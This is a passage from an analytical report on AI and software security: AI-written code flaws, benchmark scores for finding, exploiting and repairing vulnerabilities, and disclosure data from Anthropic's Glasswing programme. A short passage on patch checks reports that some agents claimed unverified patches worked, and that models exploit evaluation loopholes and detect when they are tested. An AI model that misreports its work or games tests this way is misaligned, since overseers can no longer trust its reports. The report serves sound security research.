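The tracker covers only public projects, and many companies keep their code private. Two widely repeated figures come from Apiiro, a company that sells software security tools. According to Trent's summary, Apiiro analysed real codebases and found that AI-assisted development came with 322% more privilege-escalation paths (ways for a user to gain powers they should not have) and 153% more design flaws, while simple mistakes in syntax and logic became less common.

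These figures come from Apiiro, a vendor that benefits commercially if customers worry about AI-written code. The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how much code developers produced. A 322% rise means 4.2 times as many findings. If developers had also produced four times as much code, findings per line would hardly have changed, although the company would still have many more flaws to fix. The fall in simple mistakes is plausible given how much better models have become at writing working code, and it fits the concern that scanners and single-function tests miss the flaws that matter most in AI-written software.

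Trent also repeats a claim, from unnamed secondary analyses of Veracode's data, that AI-written code has 2.7 times as many vulnerabilities as human-written code. Veracode's test of language models had no human comparison group, so it cannot be the source of that ratio.

### More code, fewer extra releases

In the earlier formula, η depends on both how much code people write and how often it is flawed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and AI eventually wrote about 90% of them. The share of pull requests that the company later reverted (undid) did not rise. The study estimates that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer had 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the reverted share fell by about a fifth.

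This is reassuring about changes that visibly break something. It is much weaker evidence about security, because developers revert a change when they notice a problem, and latent flaws are ones they haven't noticed.

Each reviewer at the company also had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. Automated review replaced part of the human review. If it catches fewer flaws than an attentive person would, a larger share will reach released software, but the study does not measure this.

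*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Commits rose by 40% with code-completion tools, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. But according to MIT Sloan, developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases than those who did not. For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases.

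Released code matters more than the number of lines written because code that never leaves a developer's computer has no users for an attacker to harm. Developers throw away prototypes and rewrite drafts, so an agent can produce thousands of lines that are never released.

However, the number of releases does not show how much new code each one contains. The program in the earlier example gains 80 new flaws a year. If the number of flaws per line of code and the quality of review stayed the same, and the amount of released code grew by 30%, in line with releases, the program would gain 104 flaws a year. Growth of 180%, in line with commits, would mean 224 flaws a year, and growth of 741%, in line with lines of code, would mean about 670. For most projects, the true figure is probably well below the last of these estimates but could easily be above the first.

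Demirer and colleagues attribute the small rise in releases to human bottlenecks. AI speeds up writing code, but releases still have to wait for the other work people do before a product can ship. This limits how many flaws reach users. A company could remove the bottleneck by letting AI approve the code it writes, which would increase the number of releases but might also weaken the checks on each one.

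Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no rise in total usage. Many of the extra apps presumably have few users. Their flaws still add to the stock of vulnerabilities, but an attacker gains less from a flaw in an app with 50 users than from one in a web server that runs on millions of machines.

### Flaws that the public record misses

Flaws in small applications are especially likely to go unrecorded. Someone may build a booking page with AI, run it for a few months and then take it down. If a customer finds a flaw, the owner can fix it without publishing an advisory, and often nobody looks for flaws at all. The owners of much private business software can also fix it without telling anyone outside. Zhao also notes that many vulnerabilities never get a public identifier. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*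 (2026) uses several AI agents to audit such applications directly instead of waiting for advisories, then removes duplicates and validates the findings.

Most AI-written code, signed or not, is also too new for its flaws to have been found. Antipov (2026), in *Доля коммитов с участием нейросетей на GitHub выросла в десять раз*, reports that the share of GitHub commits with AI involvement grew tenfold in a year. Some of that growth may reflect developers moving from code completion, which leaves no trace, to agents that sign their work. Still, if the trend is even roughly right, most of this code is less than a year old. For comparison, the median flaw in both Firefox and OpenBSD went unpatched for at least 10 months.

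Faster searching shortens the delay before flaws are found, so AI discovery tools could make the number of known AI-written flaws jump even if developers stopped adding new ones. A rising monthly count, like Georgia Tech's, therefore doesn't directly measure how fast developers are adding flaws.

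## Controlled tests of AI at finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

A controlled test lets researchers measure how many flaws a tool misses, which they can't do when they search a real program for unknown flaws. The designers either plant the flaws themselves or use old ones that people have already found and fixed. If a program contains 20 known flaws and a tool finds 15, it has missed a quarter of them.

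These tests score three abilities separately. A tool finds a flaw when it supplies an input that triggers the flaw, usually crashing the program. It exploits the flaw when it uses it to gain something an attacker would want, such as running its own code on the machine. It repairs the flaw when it removes it from the code without breaking anything else. A model can be good at one of these and much weaker at another. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but was still far behind the company's Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

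### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems built by seven teams searched for flaws in open-source C and Java programs and tried to repair them, working for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study based on the organisers' records, explains that experts made most of the flaws by hand so that language models could not rely on memorised answers.

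According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the final had 63 planted flaws. Together the teams found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of the flaws found. The teams repaired 80% of the flaws they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

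The 86% is the combined result of seven systems, so a defender running only one of them would have missed more. The search was also narrow for 30 of the 63 flaws. Zhang and colleagues note that these were in recent changes the systems had been told to check, none longer than about 1,400 lines. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model, using only fuzzing (testing with randomly altered inputs). Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven AI systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed.

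The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which the teams patched 11. All 11 were in Java programs, and the six flaws in C went unpatched, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. On either count, the teams repaired a smaller share of the real flaws they found (61% or 48%) than of the planted ones (80%). This suggests that success on planted flaws may overstate how well a system repairs real ones, though the numbers are small. The finalists kept searching after the competition and had found 83 flaws in real software by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

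### Old flaws, with and without a description

*CyberGym* (2025) is a much larger test, with 1,507 old flaws from 188 open-source projects. An agent receives a description of the flaw and the vulnerable code, and must produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. Because the agent knows what to look for, the score measures how well it reproduces a flaw, which is easier than finding one.

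Scores have risen quickly. Tech Jack Solutions lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In November, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reported 85.3% for GLM-5.3. Anyone can download its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

Ding and Wu also found that a high CyberGym score can be misleading. They judged the materials for 338 tasks (22%) inconsistent, for example because the description pointed to a different flaw from the one in the crash report. Of GLM-5.3's 1,286 successes, 89 appeared to trigger the wrong flaw and 10 lacked enough evidence to tell. Without these, the score falls to 78.8%. Apparent wrong flaws made up 21% of successes on the inconsistent tasks and 4% on the others. The lower score better measures how often the agent reproduces the intended flaw, but an agent that triggers a different flaw has still found a real mistake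 in the program. Language models made most of these judgements, and experts settled disagreements and checked a sample.

A newer test removes the description. In Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, an agent receives only a program that is known to contain a flaw. It has to find a flaw, prove it with a crash and write a patch that stops the crash without failing the developers' own tests. The test has 920 flaws in 139 projects, and the median project has about 613,000 lines of code. In a separate, easier setting, the agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and only has to write the patch. These are the results with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task:

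| Model | Patch only | Finds any flaw | Finds and repairs any flaw | Repairs the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |

The last column counts only cases in which an agent, starting from the code alone, wrote a patch that also stopped the crash in the original report. GPT-5.4 found and repaired a flaw in two-thirds of the programs, but usually not the one the test was built around. Shi, Rheem and colleagues explain that a program often has several flaws, and that one mistake can cause several different crashes.

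The 22% is more informative about depletion than the 66%. A short search usually finds a flaw, but it leaves most specific flaws in place, and these can include ones an attacker already knows about. But agents could stop after one success, so a longer search would find more.

### From a crash to a working exploit

Two public tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 launch page for that model, gives these scores, with OpenAI's models running without their usual safeguards:

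| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | not reported | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not reported | not reported | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% | 42.4% |

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that ExploitBench, on which Astra got a perfect score, supplies the flaws, the patches and debugging tools, and combines results from five attempts per flaw. All the flaws are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and models may have read about the older ones in training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the fall may come from harder flaws or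 different scoring, but the older test clearly exaggerated what the models could do with unfamiliar flaws. It also hid most of the difference between them, since Astra scored seven times as high as Sol on the new flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar problem with earlier cybersecurity tests, where top models scored too close to the maximum for large differences in their ability to write exploits to show clearly.

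### Targets with no planted flaws

Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, gives them security goals to achieve on current software and devices, without planting any flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Success could require finding a new flaw or exploiting a known one, so the score mixes the two abilities. Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were not very accurate. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty category.

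The British government's AI Security Institute tests AI models against whole networks. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

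Thesis9 also cautions that the network had no security team watching it and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The same attack might fail in a company whose staff notice it in the first hour. The institute had also switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which remain on in the public version.

Attackers may not have to wait long for a comparable model without safeguards. In July 2026, the institute and its US counterpart found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the leading models on cybersecurity tasks (cited in Montenegro, 2026, *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*). A year earlier, the gap was six to ten months.

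### Progress on the three abilities

| Ability | Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | AI Cyber Challenge, 2024 and 2025 | 37% | 86% |
| Finding | CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.4 | 30% | 68% |
| Exploiting | ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 30% | 42% |
| Exploiting | ExploitBench on recent flaws, same models | 5.5% | 39% |
| Repairing | AI Cyber Challenge, 2024 and 2025 | 25% | 68% |
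| Repairing | CyberGym-E2E (patch only), GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.4 | 59% | 87% |

All three abilities have improved quickly. The rows do not show which improved fastest, because they cover different periods and some of the tasks changed between the two scores. In CyberGym-E2E, Anthropic's and Google's models gained 15 to 18 percentage points at finding flaws but only 2 to 5 at repairing them. Their repair scores started at around 80%, which left less room to improve.

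The evidence on repair is also older. The newest repair scores here are for GPT-5.4 and models of a similar age, while the exploitation scores include GPT-6 Astra. AI companies have focused less on repair in their launch results. Endor Labs noted that the cybersecurity tests Anthropic highlighted for Claude Fable 5 mostly measured reproducing flaws and attacking systems.

### Is an exploit easier to check than a fix?

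Montenegro, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, argues that AI learned to attack before it learned to defend because attacks are easier to check. Models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can score thousands of attempts without human help. A computer can check whether an exploit works, but showing that a defence works requires ruling out every route an attacker could take, and no quick test does that. Montenegro therefore expects better models to widen the gap between attack and defence about as often as they narrow it.

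This is most convincing for tasks like spotting an intruder. Repairing a single flaw is easier to check, because the input that triggered the flaw can also test the fix. If the patched program no longer crashes and still passes the project's tests, there is at least some evidence that the patch works. Montenegro lists patching among the parts of defence that people can check. DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, said the competition gave evidence that finding a flaw can help a system write the patch.

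The CyberGym-E2E results support this. All three models in the table were much better at repairing a flaw they had proof of than at finding one. When they found a flaw themselves, they wrote a patch that passed the checks 92% to 97% of the time.

Patches that pass automatic checks can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested two fairly simple patching agents, both running language models from 2025, on the flaws planted in the AI Cyber Challenge, and gave them proof of each flaw. Experts read the patches that passed every automatic check and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%). Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash but left the underlying mistake, and others blocked only one of several ways to trigger it. One patch to an image program stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A few introduced new bugs.

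Better checking seems to reduce the share of wrong patches, which was 16% and 21% for the top two teams in the final. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several inputs, fuzzed the repaired program or had a language model review the change. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers checked submitted patches by hand after the competition, which makes DARPA's count of repairs more reliable than a score based only on automatic tests. CyberGym-E2E has no such review and counts superficial patches as successes, although its designers found that only a small fraction of patches were superficial. If a fifth of GPT-5.4's successful patches were wrong, its patch-only score would fall from 87% to about 70%.

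People also write incomplete fixes. Ding and Wu judged that in 178 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks (12%), the developers' own repair left another way to trigger the same flaw. This rate is not directly comparable with the 16% to 21% for AI patches, because the flaws and review standards differed. But since ordinary human patches may also be wrong, it is fairer to compare AI patches with them than with a perfect fix.

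The results therefore support a weaker version of Montenegro's argument. AI can draft fixes at least as readily as it finds flaws, but a successful exploit proves that a flaw exists, while a patch can pass its tests without removing the flaw. When a maintainer accepts a superficial patch, the backlog gets shorter, but the flaw stays in the code and nobody is looking for it any more. Montenegro acknowledges that attack tools are limited too, because a failed exploit does not show that a program is safe.

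Shi, Rheem and colleagues found that some agents claimed their patches worked without checking them. The test's designers had locked the test files so that agents could not change them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations and can detect when they are being tested.

### What each flaw costs

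DARPA said a task in the final cost about $152 on average, compared with bug bounties that range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Trail of Bits slides show that the $152 is the average cost of one successful submission, which could be proof of a flaw, a patch, a verdict on someone else's report or a bundle of linked findings. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models.

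At $152 each, that total would pay for about 2,400 successful submissions, far more than the number of flaws. Seven teams were searching the same programs, and Zhang and colleagues report that one faulty system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing the total by the 72 distinct flaws that DARPA counted, planted and real, gives about $5,000 per flaw. A defender running only one system would spend less than that, but more than $152, to find and repair each flaw.

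Costs in CyberGym-E2E are much lower. With a limit of $10 per task and a success rate of 66%, GPT-5.4 cost at most about $15 for each flaw it found and repaired. But every program in the test had at least one flaw, and real defenders also pay to search code that has none. The $15 also excludes human review. Haynes estimated that human review of AI-written code cost more than ten times as much as writing it.

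The budget can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.6 found and repaired a flaw in 38% of the programs with the $10 limit and 63% without it, nearly matching what GPT-5.4 achieved with the limit. The older Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.4% of an earlier set of tasks with $1 to spend on each, 19% with $10 and 34% with no limit. An attacker who can afford a long search may therefore find flaws that a defender's cheaper scan misses, even if both use the same model. Zhang and colleagues note that the AI Cyber Challenge systems ran on cloud computers with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while individual developers and small teams need tools that run cheaply on a single machine.

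## What public disclosure records show about AI discovery

Public disclosure records are the largest source of data on how many flaws AI tools are finding in the software people use, which controlled tests cannot show. These records grew very quickly in 2026.

### The totals for 2026

On 13 November 2026, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 100,222 CVE records for the year so far. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, takes this figure from The Register and compares it with the public tracker CVE.ICU, which had 97,664 records for 2026 a day later and 48,150 for all of 2025. Both 2026 counts were more than double the 2025 total, with seven weeks of the year left.

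Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). In June, *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update* (Gamblin and Leverett, 2026) forecast about 66,000 records for the whole year, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported more than 67,000 by late September. Some single releases were also very large, including Microsoft's July release, which contained 622 fixes.

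These totals are approximate. Computer Weekly reports that FIRST, an association of security teams, counted 49,972 records for 2025, about 1,800 more than CVE.ICU. VulnCheck gave a 2026 total of 93,450 in a post on 9 November, then counted 100,222 four days later. At August's pace, four days would add only about 1,400 records, so the two figures probably have different cut-off dates or counting rules. These differences are too small to cast doubt on the doubling.

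### Old flaws, new flaws and changes in reporting

A CVE record marks the disclosure of a flaw, and disclosures can double if people find more of the old flaws, developers add more new ones, or organisations publish records for flaws they would once have fixed quietly.

As an invented example, suppose a year has 52,000 extra records: 30,000 for old flaws, 12,000 for flaws in recent code and 10,000 for flaws that previously would have had no record. The 30,000 old flaws have left the latent stock, and those with a fix have left the stock altogether. The 12,000 recent flaws could mean that η has risen, or that people now find new flaws sooner. The last 10,000 reflect a change in recording practice. If instead 30,000 were recent and 12,000 were old, the total would be the same, but the split would suggest a much higher introduction rate.

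APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists several causes besides AI for the rise in CVE records, including organisations clearing backlogs of unpublished records, more advisories on GitHub, and the first sustained scrutiny of many open-source projects. By mid-May, GitHub was issuing 476% more CVE records than a year earlier, according to AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026), a summary of VulnCheck's data. GitHub said the increase came from many reporters and projects.

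Some records may not describe vulnerabilities. Jericho (2026), in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*, notes that the Linux kernel team gives CVE numbers to ordinary bug fixes because any bug could turn out to affect security. Linux had 2,308 records in the first half of 2026, more than any other vendor. gregkh, the Linux maintainer who published that count, complained that other vendors submit only the flaws they feel like submitting. A vendor with few records may therefore have secure software or may report less.

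To separate old flaws from new ones, researchers would need to know when each flaw entered the code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that CVE records do not include this date. For open-source projects, researchers could trace it through the history of changes, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD. If most of the 2026 flaws were in code from before 2022, the rise would mainly come from people working through a backlog of old flaws. Anthropic's public ledger of findings would be a good place to start. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger's entries eventually identify the project, the version of the code that Claude searched and the location of the flaw. The entries do not include when the flaw was introduced, but an outsider could use them to look it up.

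The published evidence on the age of these flaws consists mostly of individual cases. VulnCheck mentions a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, both of which Anthropic highlighted when it announced its search. PHP's two critical flaws were more than ten years old. Companies are likely to publicise very old flaws because they are impressive, so these cases are weak evidence of the typical age.

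By contrast, the flaws in OpenClaw are new, because the project itself is new. OpenClaw is an AI agent, and Georgia Tech's lab believes AI wrote most of its code. It had 495 CVE records in the first half of 2026, more than Oracle or Apple. It also had more than Anthropic, which runs the best-known AI discovery programme and which VulnCheck had credited with 442 records by November. OpenClaw's count, however, partly reflects close attention from researchers and a willingness to publish.

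### Anthropic's dashboard

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Cisco, early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself, and outsiders can follow only that work, on a public dashboard.

The process starts when Claude produces a candidate, which is a crash or a suspected flaw. Anthropic had 37,966 candidates on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them (17%) by trying to reproduce each problem, and judged 6,009 to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects. The maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports and patched 629 of the flaws.

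Most of the 5,087 reports skipped outside review. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings, and warns that these may include false alarms. Outside firms had reviewed the other 1,862. The firms judged another 4,100 or so findings to be real, but Anthropic does not count them as reported. Some are duplicates or were already known to the maintainers. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet reported many others because it lacks the capacity, so part of the backlog builds up before maintainers hear about the flaws.

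*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the first version of the dashboard, from 22 May, so readers can calculate rates over the following 164 days.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 | 8.5 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 12.8 |
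| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |

Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and the maintainers patched about three a day. Even the reviewed reports arrived more than twice as fast as the patches. The number of reports without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Anthropic sent reports faster after late August, which the average doesn't show. At that point, it had sent about 2,300 reports, and the dashboard showed 421 patches. Anthropic sent about 7 reports a day before then and about 41 a day afterwards, while patches stayed close to three a day. Faghani's model predicts this pattern once maintainers are working at full capacity. But many of the later reports were unreviewed, and maintainers had had little time to act on them.

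### How much the gap exaggerates

Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, gives three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period. Some projects fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic uses Claude to look for these fixes and probably misses some. Maintainers are also overloaded, and several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

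The first reason is much weaker now, because all 1,596 reports from before 22 May were more than five months old by 2 November. The 629 patches equal only 39% of that number, and some were for later reports, so the share of early reports patched was lower still. However, many of the early reports were unreviewed, and some may not have described real flaws.

Anthropic also wrote in May that a severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws it had reported, so the average presumably covers only patched flaws and leaves out those that take longest to fix.

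Anthropic also lowered its count of reports between the October and November versions of the dashboard, after finding that many were duplicates of its own earlier findings. It had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports by early October, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By 2 November, the count was 3,225, which suggests that about a third of the reports were duplicates or were later withdrawn. Those reports added no flaws to the stock, but maintainers may still have spent time on them.

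Companies that fix their own code can move much faster than open-source projects. Users of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Anthropic explains that these businesses were fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and privately exchanged reports. The two rates come from different groups of projects, and the 2,100 may include many minor flaws. Still, the low number of open-source patches does not mean that vulnerabilities found by AI are generally slow to fix.

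### VulnCheck's audit

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has been checking Anthropic's figures since April. In his first attempt, he found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic, but 35 were about flaws in Anthropic's own products or related software. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their partners, and only one named Glasswing. Crediting a flaw to an AI tool from these records is hard, and searching the credit field misses some finds because organisations fill it in differently.

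VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the count had risen to 442 records by 9 November, about 0.5% of all records for the year. Garrity considers that a poor result for a project that Anthropic launched with claims of thousands of severe flaws, and notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442.

Garrity's other main complaint is that Anthropic's totals do not match. Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger that first lists each finding as a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the details. *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reports 27 findings marked as fixed in June, although Anthropic had announced 88 public advisories. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*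 (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Anthropic's separate list of CVE records had 70 entries, while the main ledger contained 82. Garrity suspected that AI had helped produce the ledger and that people had not checked it enough.

In November, the ledger listed 217 findings as fixed, only 15 more than two months earlier, and VulnCheck called this a staggering failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the dashboard counted 629 patches on the same date. By that measure, maintainers had added about 208 patches since late August. A delay in the ledger may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing a flaw's details. VulnCheck's own data also suggest that fixes had not stalled. Its list of credited CVE records grew from 300 in late September to 442 in early November, and vendors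 usually publish a record when they have a fix.

VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates in the ledger. Anthropic uses this label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same flaw. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which Garrity took as confirmation of an earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. However, Anthropic marks a finding that repeats a publicly known issue as withdrawn, and only 419 findings were withdrawn for any reason. The duplicates are therefore evidence that Claude often reports the same flaw twice, not that other people rediscovered the flaws.

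Better evidence of rediscovery comes from the 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 were among the 202 fixed findings in September's ledger, the overlap was about 9%, within the 6% to 13% range in the older studies. That figure probably leaves out flaws that someone else had found but nobody had patched yet.

Garrity's doubts about the claim that 94.2% of findings are real are better supported. The rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed, and it may not apply to the rest because Anthropic prioritizes those that seem most severe. It also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Maintainers can reject a much larger share of reports. By early November, the maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports and decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

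In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic says it is limited by the number of people available to confirm findings. In response, it offers a free scanner that sends unreviewed reports to projects that sign up. These projects don't have to wait for Anthropic to review the findings, but their maintainers must do the checking themselves. In *OSS Scanner* (2026), Anthropic recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of severe flaws.

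### Inflated severity ratings

In September, Garrity compared Claude's and maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity suspected that Claude was working from generic instructions, and criticised Anthropic for leaving out the component scores that would explain each rating.

In May, Claude rated only 27% of all its candidates (6,202 of 23,019) as high or critical. Anthropic deals with the most severe candidates first, so the findings that reach a maintainer are mostly ones Claude rated highly. When people select findings by an imperfect score, they pick out many that it overestimates, so a second opinion will usually be lower. Some of the drop from 91.5% to 51.3% would therefore occur even if Claude's ratings were right on average.

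The outside firms also lowered many of the ratings, though by less. By May, they had confirmed 1,587 flaws that Claude considered high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 1,094 of them (69%). Maintainers know better than an outside firm how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, but they may have reasons to play down a flaw.

Inflated severity ratings can delay important repairs. If a project receives ten reports marked critical and only five deserve the rating, maintainers who work through them in order may fix minor flaws while serious ones wait.

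Across the whole catalogue, by contrast, the share of records rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026). It also reports nearly 50% more records in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If both comparisons cover the same period, the number of critical flaws fell by about a quarter. Much of the growth would then consist of less serious flaws, which fits Google's observation that AI agents mostly find medium- and high-risk flaws.

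### Flaws that partners find in private

The open-source programme may be a small part of Glasswing. In October, Anthropic announced that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The open-source search had added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical.

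If the partners' figure is right, they found more flaws in four months than everyone added to the CVE catalogue in more than ten months. Many of these flaws would never appear in the catalogue because they are in private systems. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems during the first month and rated 400 of them high or critical. The public record could therefore miss most of what AI tools find.

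But the 129,000 figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders cannot check it. The partners may also define a vulnerability differently. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because many partners did not take part in the survey. This assumes that those partners found about as much as the ones that responded, but partners with a lot to report may have been more willing to answer.

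The size of the stock of vulnerabilities depends more on how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners have repaired than on how many were found. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough, even though its partners had found many flaws.

### Other organisations' discovery programmes

Others are finding vulnerabilities too. Between January and mid-May, VulnCheck recorded increases in CVE records of 563% for Chrome, 181% for the software company VMware and 132% for the computer maker HPE. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* names Microsoft's AI discovery system, MDASH, alongside Glasswing. OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, and a tool called Codex Security.

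Smaller companies have also found important flaws. An agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software without human direction. AISLE, a security start-up, found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. The CVE record credits both companies. XBOW, which builds AI tools for testing websites, took part in early tests of Mythos Preview and judged it much better than earlier models at attacking web applications, but that result does not show how many flaws the model has found in real software.

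Cornelißen runs KIberschutz, a small German programme that has reported 120 findings in 15 projects. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of Anthropic's reports. KIberschutz and Anthropic send each project a similar number of reports, averaging 8 and 7.5, so the number per project does not explain the difference. Cornelißen attributes it to checking every finding and including proof before a maintainer sees it. The choice of projects and the age of the reports could also matter, and Cornelißen has an interest in the comparison. If this explanation is right, better checking before a report can raise the repair rate r without more work from maintainers.

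### How much of the rise is due to AI

Direct counts of vulnerabilities found with AI are low. The Next Web reports that in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI. If no month had fewer disclosures than January, these were at most about 3.5% of all vulnerabilities disclosed in that half-year.

Yet Josh Bressers, also of VulnCheck, told The Register that AI-driven discovery accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing". Both statements can be true if most people who use AI don't mention it. A CVE record need not name the tool used to find the flaw, and many researchers now use AI routinely. VulnCheck cites Naveen Sunkavally, who found a flaw in the messaging software ActiveMQ with Claude's help and always has Claude take a first look at source code. A count based on credits would miss flaws found this way by researchers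 who don't mention using AI.

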